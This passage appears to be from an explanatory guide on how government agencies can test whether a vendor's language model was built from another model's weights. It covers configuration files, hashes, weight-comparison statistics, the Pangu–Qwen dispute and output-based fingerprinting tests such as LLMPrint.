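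Rakuten had disclosed its base models before. A description of RakutenAI-7B hosted by NVIDIA says that the model's starting weights came from Mistral 7B, a French model. Rakuten's card for its next model, RakutenAI-2.0, names RakutenAI-7B as the base, so a reader could trace RakutenAI-2.0 back to Mistral 7B. For Rakuten AI 3.0, one link is missing, and this affects the compressed copy of the model. The copy's page says that it has the same licence as its base model, Rakuten AI 3.0, but does not mention DeepSeek's licence.

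Another part of the Japanese government, the Digital Agency, does ask about origins. In December 2025 it invited companies to offer domestic language models for GENAI, its AI platform for government staff. Applicants had to state whether they had built the model from scratch or from another language model, according to the agency's *Selection Results for Domestic Large Language Models* (2026). The agency then tested each model with 50 questions that the companies had not seen. The sample questions include a request to summarise a treaty that does not exist and a question about Japanese grammar. A fine-tuned foreign model could answer all of these well, so the test did not verify applicants' statements about their models' origins. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a later trial, with models from five companies, that will inform paid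 procurement. The agency could ask these companies for their files before it signs any contracts.

### Reading the files

Suppose Birch, the vendor in the benefits agency example, delivers its claims model as a folder of files. The agency suspects that Birch started from the public model Cedar, so it compares Birch's files with Cedar's. The table gives known or typical cases in which each clue would mislead the agency.

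| Clue | A match without shared weights | Shared weights without a match |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and dimensions | OpenLLaMA and Llama | Sheared-Llama and Llama 2 |
| Tokenizer | StableLM and Pythia | RakutenAI-7B and Mistral 7B |
| Licence and notice files | A developer who reused only code | A vendor who deleted the parent's licence |
| File hash | Practically impossible | Rakuten AI 3.0 and its compressed copy |

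A reviewer can start with the configuration file, a short text file, usually called config.json, that software reads to build an empty network of the right shape before loading the weights. One line gives the type of architecture, and others give the number of layers and the width, which is the length of the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. A vendor can rename the type if it also supplies matching code, but the dimensions are harder to change because the weights would no longer fit.

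Several matching dimensions may amount to only one piece of evidence. DeepSeek V3's 671 billion weights, for example, follow almost entirely from its other settings. It has experts in 58 of its 61 layers, with 256 in each, apart from a shared one. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, so the experts contain

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 × 256 × 58 ≈ 654 billion weights.

A developer who copies DeepSeek's design will get roughly the same total parameter count, with or without DeepSeek's weights. An official who treats the matching width, layers, experts and total as four independent pieces of evidence would therefore overstate the case. Together they show that one developer used the other's design.

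The agency can next compare the tokenizers' vocabularies entry by entry. Unrelated models can share a tokenizer because developers often reuse one that is free and works well. Cisco gives StableLM and Pythia as an example of unrelated models, yet both use a tokenizer made for an earlier model called GPT-NeoX. A developer can also change the tokenizer when building on another model. Rakuten started from Mistral's weights but extended the vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 48,000 so that RakutenAI-7B could handle Japanese more efficiently. If it kept all the old entries, they make up 67% of the new vocabulary, just below the 70% that Upstage's chief executive described as usual for tokenizers of the same family.

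People write the licence files, notices and model card, so these can be wrong or incomplete. A notice in Birch's files that names Cedar's developer would still be hard to explain away. The agency should ask what the notice covers, since it might apply to only a few hundred lines of reused code. The agency should also read earlier versions of the files. Public repositories normally keep a record of changes, which can reveal a removed licence or a notice added after a complaint.

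### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from the full contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 256 binary digits. Changing a single digit anywhere in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If Birch's weight file has the same hash as Cedar's, Birch is delivering an exact copy of Cedar.

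A buyer can infer almost nothing about descent from a different hash, because any fine-tuning or compression changes the hash. A compressed copy of Rakuten AI 3.0, which stores most weights in 4 bits each, scores 84.69 on a standard knowledge test, against 85.27 for the original, but the two weight files must have different hashes.

An agency could hash each block of weights separately to detect a frozen component inside an otherwise new model, such as the audio encoder that Naver declared. This works only if the vendor stored the weights in the same format, and even light fine-tuning of the component would prevent a match.

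Cryptographic signing also identifies the publisher. Birch would calculate a hash for every file, put the hashes in a list and sign the list with a private key, a secret number that only Birch holds. The agency would use the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculate the hashes to check that no file has changed. It would also need a reliable way to know that the public key belongs to Birch.

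None of these calculations depends on how Birch obtained the weights. If Birch fine-tuned Cedar, renamed it and signed the result, the signature would be valid. Birch could also sign a statement that it had trained the model from scratch. The signature would prove that Birch had made the statement, but not that it was true. An AI bill of materials, which European documentation rules may encourage vendors to provide, has the same limit.

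Signing still lets an agency confirm that the model it installs is the one it tested. If a vendor openly builds on Cedar, a signature from Cedar's developer also lets the agency check that the vendor started with a genuine copy. But the customer has no files to hash for a product like Composer 2, which runs on the vendor's servers. Even if the vendor sent a signed list of files, the customer would have to trust that the servers were running them.

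### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free, open-source tool, combines several of these checks with a comparison of weights. It can compare two models directly. It can also scan one model against a database of about 150 base models, which would help an agency that had no particular ancestor in mind.

The kit begins with the configuration files and, if two models have identical specifications, classifies them as related without examining the weights. This shortcut is risky because, as Cisco acknowledges, a configuration file cannot show whether a developer copied weights or trained them independently. The two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different random weights had the same design, so the kit might well classify them as related. For Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3, a match at this stage would only repeat what KOCPC had read in the configuration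 file.

If the specifications are inconclusive, the kit compares the models' weights. It compares the sizes of the numbers that represent each token and how those numbers relate to one another. It also compares the normalisation weights, how the overall strength of the weights varies with depth, and a sample of individual weights. It combines these comparisons into a score from 0 to 1 and uses 0.70 as the dividing line. The kit reports tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the score because Cisco found that including it would produce false positives.

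Cisco calls the normalisation weights a stable fingerprint because fine-tuning barely changes them. Descendants will therefore match their parents, but unrelated models can match too, at least when the tester uses cosine similarity, which is why Ko's accusation against Upstage failed. The kit is less likely to make this mistake because normalisation is only one of its five measures, and another, which compares weights directly, should score near zero for models trained separately.

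Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs and reported four errors. All four seem to have been related pairs that the kit missed, in which a developer had rebuilt the vocabulary or distilled a model into a much smaller one. The misses on distilled models may not be real errors, since distillation usually passes on no weights.

No false positives in 56 pairs is encouraging, but the sample is small. A tool that wrongly matched 5% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors in 56 pairs. At that rate, a scan against 150 unrelated models would produce seven or eight false matches. Cisco also chose the test pairs and has a commercial interest in customers worrying about where their models come from. Because the code is public and runs on an ordinary processor, an agency can repeat the test with its own control models. Before questioning Birch about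 a match, the agency should check that the result came from the weights and not from the configuration file alone.

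## Llama 2 and its descendants

A buyer with access to the weights of two models can test them for shared ancestry without relying on configuration files or licence notices. Researchers have tried many such tests on Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Other developers have openly built on it, so researchers know in advance which models the tests should identify as related.

Zhu and colleagues collected 21 public models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama. Six were separate base models, and the other 15 were fine-tuned versions of those six. The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are not.

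### The exact test

Each layer of these models contains a block of several thousand units. A unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, applies a simple function to the result and multiplies the output by its outgoing weights. Suppose that a block in Cedar, the open-weight model in the benefits agency example, has only three units, with incoming weights of 5, −3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 1, 2 and 3. In this example, the function replaces negative results with zero, and the block adds up the three weighted outputs.

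For an input of 1, the three units contribute 5, 0 and 3, so the block's output is 8. If the third unit moves to the front with both its weights, the contributions are 3, 5 and 0, and the output is still 8. The order of the units never affects the output, because a sum is the same in any order.

Training doesn't favour any order either. Developers draw the starting weights of all the units from the same distribution, and the usual training methods update a unit in the same way wherever it sits. If Cedar's units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. So an unrelated model should resemble Cedar no more closely with its units in their actual order than in a shuffled one.

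Suppose Alder fine-tuned Cedar and got incoming weights of 4, −2 and 1, while Birch trained its own model and got 2, 4 and −1. The agency can measure the distance between two models by subtracting matching weights, squaring the differences and adding the results. Three units can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of the vendor's units | Alder's distance from Cedar | Birch's distance from Cedar |
|---|---|---|
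| 1, 2, 3 (as delivered) | 2 | 62 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 26 | 22 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 98 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 74 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 74 | 70 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 26 | 86 |

Alder's model is closest to Cedar when its units are in the order Alder delivered. None of the other five orders comes as close, so the p-value is 1/6. Four of the six orders bring Birch's model at least as close to Cedar as the delivered order does, so its p-value is 4/6. Birch's units happen to fit Cedar's quite well in the order 2, 3, 1, so a tester who searched for the best order and reported only that distance could make an unrelated model look like a copy.

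With three units, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. A real block has too many possible orders to list, so the tester compares the delivered order with a random sample of them. With the 99 copies that Zhu and colleagues used, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take almost a million copies.

They therefore developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, and then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

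*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)),

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position within each pair. Alder's units pair with Cedar's in the original order, so every *d* is 0 and *r* is 1. Birch's best pairing is 2, 3, 1, which gives differences of 1, 1 and −2 and an *r* of 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. For unrelated models the pairing is as good as random. Statisticians know how *r* behaves for random orders, so the tester can look up the p-value without shuffling anything.

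The 7B models have 32 such blocks, each giving a separate p-value. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, adds up their logarithms, so a weak resemblance that recurs in every block is strong evidence. If all 32 blocks had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 0.00000002.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Descends from it? | p-value, 99 shuffled copies | p-value, paired units |
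|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, Meta's earlier model | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The test separated all 69 related pairs from the others. Llemma was one of the harder cases because it was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of what Meta had used for Llama 2. Vicuna descends from Llama 2 in version 1.5 but not in version 1.1, so a vendor can change a product's ancestry in what looks like a routine update. The agency would have to repeat the test after each major release.

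Zhu and colleagues also ran the faster version on larger models. It linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. For Palmyra-Fin-70B, which has the same architecture, the p-value was 0.54.

Earlier researchers concluded that the distance between two models' weights was a poor guide to ancestry, because some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. The shuffled copies largely solve this problem by showing what distance to expect for each pair if the models are unrelated. The tester therefore no longer has to compare raw distances across pairs.

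### A test that can locate shared parts

The exact test requires two models with the same architecture and can miss a relation if the vendor has reordered the units. Zhu and colleagues' second test has neither limitation. In Llama and many similar models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results. A vendor who moves a unit has to move both sets with it.

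The tester gives both models the same text and records the gate and up results of every unit. The tester then pairs the units of the two models twice, once using only the gate results and once using only the up results. If both models descend from Cedar, each unit in one has a real counterpart in the other, and both pairings should match it to that counterpart even if its position has changed. Units in unrelated models have no real counterparts, so the two pairings should agree only by chance.

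Suppose the gate results pair Cedar's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 with Birch's units 3, 1, 4 and 2. If the up results also give 3, 1, 4, 2, the rank correlation between the two pairings is 1, even though no unit is in its original place. If the up results give 4, 3, 2, 1 instead, the correlation is 0.

For all 69 related pairs, this test gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. But nobody has proved that the test gives exact p-values, so confidence in it depends on results like these.

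In a tougher trial, the researchers replaced one of Vicuna 1.5's 32 blocks with a randomly initialized block twice as wide and trained it to imitate the original. They repeated this for each of the other blocks in turn. The test still matched every replacement to Llama 2. This suggests that the test can detect a relation even when a block has been replaced and retrained, but it also means that a match in one block doesn't prove that someone copied that block's weights.

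The test can also compare individual layers, so it can show which parts two models share. Meta had said that it made two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 blocks in the 8B model with each of the 28 in the 3B model, making 896 comparisons, and counted a value below 0.0001 as a match. If the values behave like p-values, unrelated blocks would produce about 0.09 false matches in total. The matches showed which blocks Meta had probably kept. Within the first block, Meta seems to have kept units from throughout the original 14,336, not just the first 8,192.

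*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) used a different method to trace the 1B model. It found that the model's 16 layers came from layers 0 to 5 of the 8B model, every third layer from 8 to 29, and layers 30 and 31. A pattern this regular is hard to explain except as planned pruning. Layer matching would be most useful to governments for products that are only partly independent, like Naver's entry in the South Korean contest or StripedHyena. An agency could ask the vendor which parts it borrowed and then check the answer.

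### AWM and the meaning of zero errors

Other methods produce a similarity score with no p-value. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to work even after a developer has changed a model heavily. The method starts with the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each position in these lists is a channel, and the same channels run through the whole model.

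The method first has to find which channels in the two models correspond. Using the tokens that both vocabularies contain, it calculates the cosine similarity between every channel of one model and every channel of the other. A standard algorithm for assignment problems, such as allocating workers to jobs, then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The method ignores plus and minus signs while matching and corrects for them afterwards.

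The second step compares the weights used in attention, the part of each layer that relates the pieces of a text to one another. For each model, the method makes a table of how similar each channel's attention weights are to every other channel's. Suppose that channels 7 and 12 have very similar weights in Cedar and channels 7 and 30 have nearly opposite ones. A fine-tuned copy should show the same pattern. The method then calculates how well the two tables agree. If *K* and *L* are the tables after centring, which removes their averages, the score is

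Σ*KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / (√Σ*Kᵢⱼ*² × √Σ*Lᵢⱼ*²).

This measure is called centred kernel alignment. It has the same form as the cosine similarity that misled Upstage's accuser, but centring removes the shared average that caused his error. Zeng and colleagues use a version that also corrects a bias in small samples, so the score can range from −1 to 1. The final result is the average absolute value of the score over all layers.

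They tested the method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related models had gone through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, pruning, an extension to images, or further pre-training on as many as 5.5 trillion tokens. Some had been upcycled, meaning that a developer had reused an ordinary model's weights to make a mixture-of-experts model. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Each comparison took less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

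As with Cisco's kit, zero errors on the unrelated pairs does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the method wrongly matches a fraction *q* of unrelated pairs, the chance that it makes no mistake on 90 of them is (1 − *q*)⁹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 0.033.

So the test rules out, with 95% confidence, a false positive rate above about 3.3%. By the same calculation, zero misses on 60 related pairs rules out a miss rate above about 4.9%. Both limits hold only if the pairs are independent and typical of those a buyer will encounter. The limits are higher if the same models appear in many pairs, or if the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the scores.

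The true rate may be far lower than 3.3%, but a buyer who compares a product with many base models can't assume that. Researchers would need to test about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error to bring the limit down to one in a thousand. The exact test's false positive rate follows from the mathematics, so an agency can demand a p-value below one in a billion. However, AWM covers pruned and upcycled models, which the exact test can't handle.

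### Other fingerprints

GhostSpec, the method introduced in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compares models by their singular values, which measure how strongly a grid of weights stretches the numbers passing through it in each of its main directions. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change these values, so GhostSpec doesn't need to match units or channels. It compares the large values because earlier research found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. In a preliminary trial, Llama 2's fine-tuned versions differed from it by 0.0002 on average, compared with 0.0183 for unrelated models.

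GhostSpec's main addition is a way to align models of different depths. It looks for the best in-order match between their layers, with a penalty for each skipped layer. On 55 pairs, the better of its two versions reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no false matches and no missed relations. That score uses the best possible cut-off, so a buyer who had to choose one beforehand would probably do slightly worse.

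Singular values also take up much less space than the weights. A vendor that refused to hand over its model could perhaps calculate the singular values and send only those, though the agency would have to trust that they came from the product it had bought.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two fingerprints with a measure that amounts to squaring their Pearson correlation, so a pattern and its exact opposite (*r* = −1) would count as a perfect match.

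*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for traces of a model's random starting weights. Even before training, a model favours some tokens over others. When the researchers fed 10,000 random sequences to an untrained model, about 20% of the tokens accounted for 80% of its predictions. The favoured tokens depended on the seed, the number from which the computer generates the starting weights. Training left only a faint trace of this preference. The correlation between the trained and untrained models settled at about 0.006, slightly but consistently above chance.

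Their test finds the outputs each model is least likely to produce, then checks whether the two models rank random inputs similarly on the outputs that appear in both sets. It matched trained models to their own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01. It also distinguished small models that differed only in their seed and were trained on the same data in the same order. The other fingerprints they tried could not do this early in training.

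The 2026 conference version of *SeedPrints* warns that most evaluations look only at fine-tuned models, where detection is much easier, and that this may give "a false sense of safety". Most of the 69 related pairs in the Llama test are of this easier kind. Agencies should therefore ask whether a tool's developer has tested it on models with as much further training as the product in question.

Shang, Li and colleagues, in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights with behaviour. Roughly, if Alder is a fine-tuned version of Cedar, then Alder's knowledge should equal Cedar's plus whatever the change in weights added. Their method represents each of these as a list of numbers and checks that the two sides match. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 and report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators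 and language models. Governments buy all three, but most other methods here apply only to language models.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro and Qwen 2.5

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had upcycled the Alibaba model instead of training its own from scratch. Huawei denied this and said it had developed and trained Pangu Pro independently.

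The accusation relied on a simple fingerprint. Each layer has four grids of attention weights, and the accusers calculated the standard deviation of each grid, which measures how widely its weights spread around their average. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer. They then compared the curves of different models using Pearson correlation.

| Grid of attention weights | Correlation between Pangu Pro and Qwen2.5-14B |
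|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Unlike Upstage's accuser, this group included control models from the start. Most other pairs among the twelve models it compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also showed that the curves stayed similar in a documented case of upcycling, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE.

Those controls also show that the measure is weak, because unrelated models scored 0.3 to 0.7 when they would average about 0 on a good measure. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and models can easily follow the same broad trend. For example, if the spread of the weights is 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 in Cedar's four layers and 2.0, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.8 in Birch's, the correlation is 0.94 simply because both curves rise. Different models within the Qwen family also reached 0.9, so 0.927 was not far outside the range the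 accusers had already seen.

Tong and colleagues later found that the same statistic can be high for unrelated models and low for related ones. The correlation was 0.950 between a small model and another that had started from different random weights, while a true descendant further trained on computer code scored only 0.489. Their models had 12 layers, so each curve had fewer points than Pangu's and the correlations were more affected by chance. Even so, a government should not cancel a contract over a correlation of 0.927 on this measure.

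Zhang then applied a much stronger method to the same two models. It uses the 101,486 tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Each model represents a token by 5,120 numbers, one per channel, and the method calculates the rotation that best turns one model's numbers into the other's. If one model derives from the other, this rotation should largely map each channel onto a single channel in the other model, whereas for unrelated models it should spread each channel across all of the other model's channels.

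To measure this, the method finds the best one-to-one pairing of channels and adds up how strongly each one maps onto its partner. The total, *c*, would be 5,120 for a perfect match. Zhang's estimate of the p-value for *n* channels is

p ≤ *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2).

The factor *n*! is the number of possible pairings. It corrects for the method picking the best of them. A buyer comparing a product with many possible ancestors needs a stricter cut-off for the same reason. With 5,120 channels, totals below about 278 are compatible with chance under the formula. Pangu Pro and Qwen2.5-14B had a total of 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10⁻³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

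The total of 3,862 should not be taken literally because, as Zhang points out, his mathematics assumes perfect precision, while computers store weights in rounded form. He says rounding errors could at worst halve the total, but 1,931 would still be about seven times what chance could plausibly produce. The attention weights and some of the feed-forward weights also matched.

Zhang's controls suggest that shared training data does not explain the match. His method found no significant link between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, or between DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have similar architectures. He also trained four small models, using two seeds and two datasets. The method linked the models with the same seed and different data, but not those with the same data and different seeds.

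Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B, which came out about nine months earlier. His evidence is strong and hard to reconcile with Huawei's account, so the original accusers were probably right about the models, even though their statistic could not have proved it. Both sets of weights are public, so Huawei or anyone else can repeat the comparison. Zhang says it takes less than an hour on a personal computer.

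The same test would suit the disputes in South Korea and Japan. Zhang's method needs at least as many shared tokens as channels, and Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air share about 80,000 tokens and have 4,096 channels each. For Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 would be a good control because its architecture is close to DeepSeek's. If Rakuten's model matched DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 did not, a shared architecture could not explain the resemblance.

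### What the weights cannot show

All these comparisons require access to both models. An agency can't run them on a product like Composer 2 unless the vendor provides the weights or lets the agency run the test on the vendor's premises. SeedPrints is a partial exception because one version needs only the model's scores for each possible next token, but many commercial services don't provide all of these scores. The agency also needs the suspected ancestor, so if Birch had licensed an unpublished model from another company, a search through public base models would find nothing.

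The tests give the same result if Alder built on Birch, if Birch built on Alder or if both built on Cedar, so a match doesn't show who copied whom. Release dates can help, as they did with Pangu, and so can training records. Zhang's experiment with seeds suggests that a match could also arise without copying. Two companies that used the same public training code and never changed its default seed could in principle start from identical weights, and their models would then test as related.

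Some fingerprints also give high similarity scores to unrelated models. REEF, an earlier method, compares how two models represent the same text internally. Zhang found that it scored some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two unrelated models, above 0.8. He suggests that models trained on trillions of tokens come to represent language in similar ways. In GhostSpec's trials, REEF gave the unrelated pair of Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5-6B a score of 0.83, almost as high as the 0.85 to 0.89 it gave Mistral's descendants. An official reading a supplier's report should check whether the similarity score was calculated from the model's weights or from its internal responses to text.

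A vendor can defeat some of these methods by deliberately altering a copied model, so failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one.

Distilled models generally pass, since they count as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. But some developers start a "distilled" model from part of the larger model's weights before training it on that model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT2 as a relative of GPT-2, and their second test gave the pair a value of about 10⁻⁶³. If Birch says it only distilled Cedar, the agency should still compare the weights.

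## Testing a model through its interface alone

Cursor's customers could not have run the weight tests on Composer 2, because Cursor gave them access only to the model's outputs. A buyer in that position can still look for signs of ancestry in the outputs, although they are less reliable evidence than weights.

### Agreement on the next word

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried interface-only testing on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Their method relies on the tendency of a fine-tuned model to still often continue a sentence with the same word as its parent.

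The tester sends the same prompts to two models and counts how often both produce the same next token. Almost any model will continue "To be or not to" with "be", so a match on that prompt is not evidence that the two are related. The researchers therefore used sentence openings that could continue in several ways, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate".

Suppose the benefits agency has only query access to Birch's claims product and suspects that Birch fine-tuned Cedar. It sends 1,000 prompts to both models, and they agree on 620, or 62%. It sends the same prompts to ten control models, and the closest of them agrees with Birch's model on 480, or 48%. The z-score measures the gap between the two rates in units of its likely random error:

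z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52/1,000) ≈ 6.4.

If Cedar and the control really agreed with Birch's model equally often, a gap this large would arise about once in ten billion tests.

With ten controls, the agency makes ten such comparisons, so it has to correct for multiple tests. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni method. The agency sorts the ten p-values and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. It concludes that Birch's model descends from Cedar only if all ten pass. The result usually depends on the closest control, because it has the largest p-value.

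### How a bad control changes the answer

The z-score shows that Birch's model resembles Cedar more than it resembles the controls. Whether that indicates descent depends on which controls are used. Throughout the table, Birch's model agrees with Cedar on 62% of the prompts, and only the closest control changes.

| Closest control | Agreement with Birch's model | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
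| A separate model much like Cedar | 48% | 6.4 | Related |
| A model with little in common with Cedar | 33% | 13.6 | Related |
| A separate model trained on Cedar's data | 60% | 0.9 | Not established |
| A fine-tuned Cedar that the agency thought was unrelated | 61% | 0.5 | Not established |

The poorly matched control gives the highest z-score, and would do so even if Birch were not derived from Cedar. Two of the public models in the study, both called Pythia, were trained separately on nearly the same text. They agreed on 62% of prompts, while the average pair of base models agreed on 33%. A tester who compared the two Pythias using only average controls would get a z-score of 13.6 and wrongly conclude that one descends from the other.

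*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) demonstrated this error with a larger pair of Pythia models. The two models were trained separately but agreed 80% of the time, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant only 77% of the time. None of the ten control models from the original study exceeded 65%, so the test wrongly indicated that the pair was related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from text that most of the models had probably seen in training, which may have made the agreement unusually high. However, the 62% agreement in the original study suggests that the problem is not limited to such prompts.

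An agency would therefore want a control trained on much the same data as Cedar, but for most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows what the training data was. A high z-score is a good reason to ask Birch for its weights or training records, but not to cancel its contract.

### What 90 to 95% precision means

Nikolić and colleagues report that with 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the test's findings of descent were correct (precision), and the test found 80 to 90% of real descendants (recall).

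To calculate these figures, the researchers needed to know which models were related, so they built two collections from Hugging Face. The smaller one has ten well-known base models and ten fine-tuned versions of each, all declared as such by their uploaders. The larger one has 57 base models, 383 descendants and 148 models with no known parent. Where uploaders had not declared a parent, the researchers inferred one from the model's name, its description or closely matching weights. Some of these labels may be wrong. They also mostly cover models from developers who were open about their base model, whereas a government most needs the test for vendors who are not.

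The precision also depends on the mix of models tested. About 72% of those in the larger collection were descendants. If most of an agency's vendors have told the truth, a larger share of its positive findings will be false.

In the larger collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test can detect smaller similarities, and more of these come from something other than descent.

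The researchers also tested pairs in which the tester already suspected a particular parent, as the agency suspects Cedar. Precision then rose to nearly 100%. But they had picked the wrong parents at random, so most were easy to rule out. In practice, a tester usually suspects a model that resembles the product, which makes a false match more likely.

The set of controls can also be too small. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the smaller collection and below 10% in the larger one, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. A claims model would need controls that also handle official or medical text.

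An agency that pays for each request can use fewer prompts by generating 64 candidates for each prompt it needs and keeping the one on which the known models disagree most. The researchers used this method to cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 with about the same accuracy, although the p-values lost their usual guarantee.

### Traces of training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for the order of a model's training examples, which two separate training runs should not share. Models predict examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. If Alder fine-tuned Cedar, Alder's model should still predict the text from late in Cedar's training slightly better than the text from early in it.

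Cedar's developer has to disclose which passages it trained Cedar on and when, and must have shuffled them randomly before training. The tester then scores each passage by how probable it is under Alder's model. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the tester subtracts the score from a reference model known to be unrelated to Cedar. Finally, the tester calculates the rank correlation between these adjusted scores and the passages' positions in Cedar's training.

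Suppose Cedar's developer shuffled four passages and trained on them in the order C, A, D, B. Tests of Alder's model then show increasing familiarity with the passages in exactly that order. Four passages have 24 possible orders. If Alder's model has no connection with Cedar's training, the shuffle was equally likely to produce any of them, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. The p-value is exact because the only randomness it relies on is the developer's own shuffle. This holds even if Alder trained on the same four passages, as long as Alder's order was chosen independently of Cedar's.

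Real tests need far more passages because the effect is tiny. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. But with a million passages, chance correlations usually stay within about 0.001 of zero, so even a correlation of 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence.

Tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results for the Pythia models came from versions that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The tests also exposed an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, one Pythia model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the text it had memorised matched the training order of the original dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers had been using this model for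 years to study how training works.

The test costs little to run. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The number of requests is a bigger obstacle. Their estimate assumes seven requests for each of 8 million short passages, or 56 million in total. At 100 requests a second, that would take six and a half days, and a vendor would notice.

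Disclosure is harder to obtain. The developers of Pythia and OLMo published their training data and its order, but open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba generally do not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could reveal only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Even then, a government that suspects a vendor of building on a foreign model would need the foreign developer's help.

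The agency would also have to trust the training order it received. A developer that wanted to accuse Alder could measure how well Alder's model predicted each passage and then invent an order to match. To prevent this, the agency could accept only a training order whose hash the developer had published before Alder released its product.

### LLMPrint

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a test that requires no training records. LLMPrint uses the base model's weights to construct about 300 unusual prompts for which that model has a slight, characteristic preference between two words. The tester then checks whether the suspect product has the same preferences. Hu and colleagues presented the paper at the ACL conference on language technology in July 2026.

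LLMPrint was tested on five base models, 463 fine-tuned versions and 230 compressed ones. Using only the text the models returned, it recognised 87 to 96% of the fine-tuned descendants and 81 to 98% of the compressed ones, depending on the base model. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of models that descended from something else. An earlier tool, LLMmap, recognised 79% of the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and wrongly matched 8% of the others. The fine-tuned descendants that LLMPrint missed had usually lost much of their general ability.

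LLMPrint looks like the most practical of the three tests for an agency that suspects a particular open-weight model. Cedar's weights are public, so the agency could prepare the prompts itself in about 60 hours on one graphics card. However, the unrelated models in the main trials all came from different base models. The published results don't include a test of LLMPrint on two models trained separately on the same data, like the Pythia pair for which the agreement test gave a misleading result.

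### Whether the service runs the model in the contract

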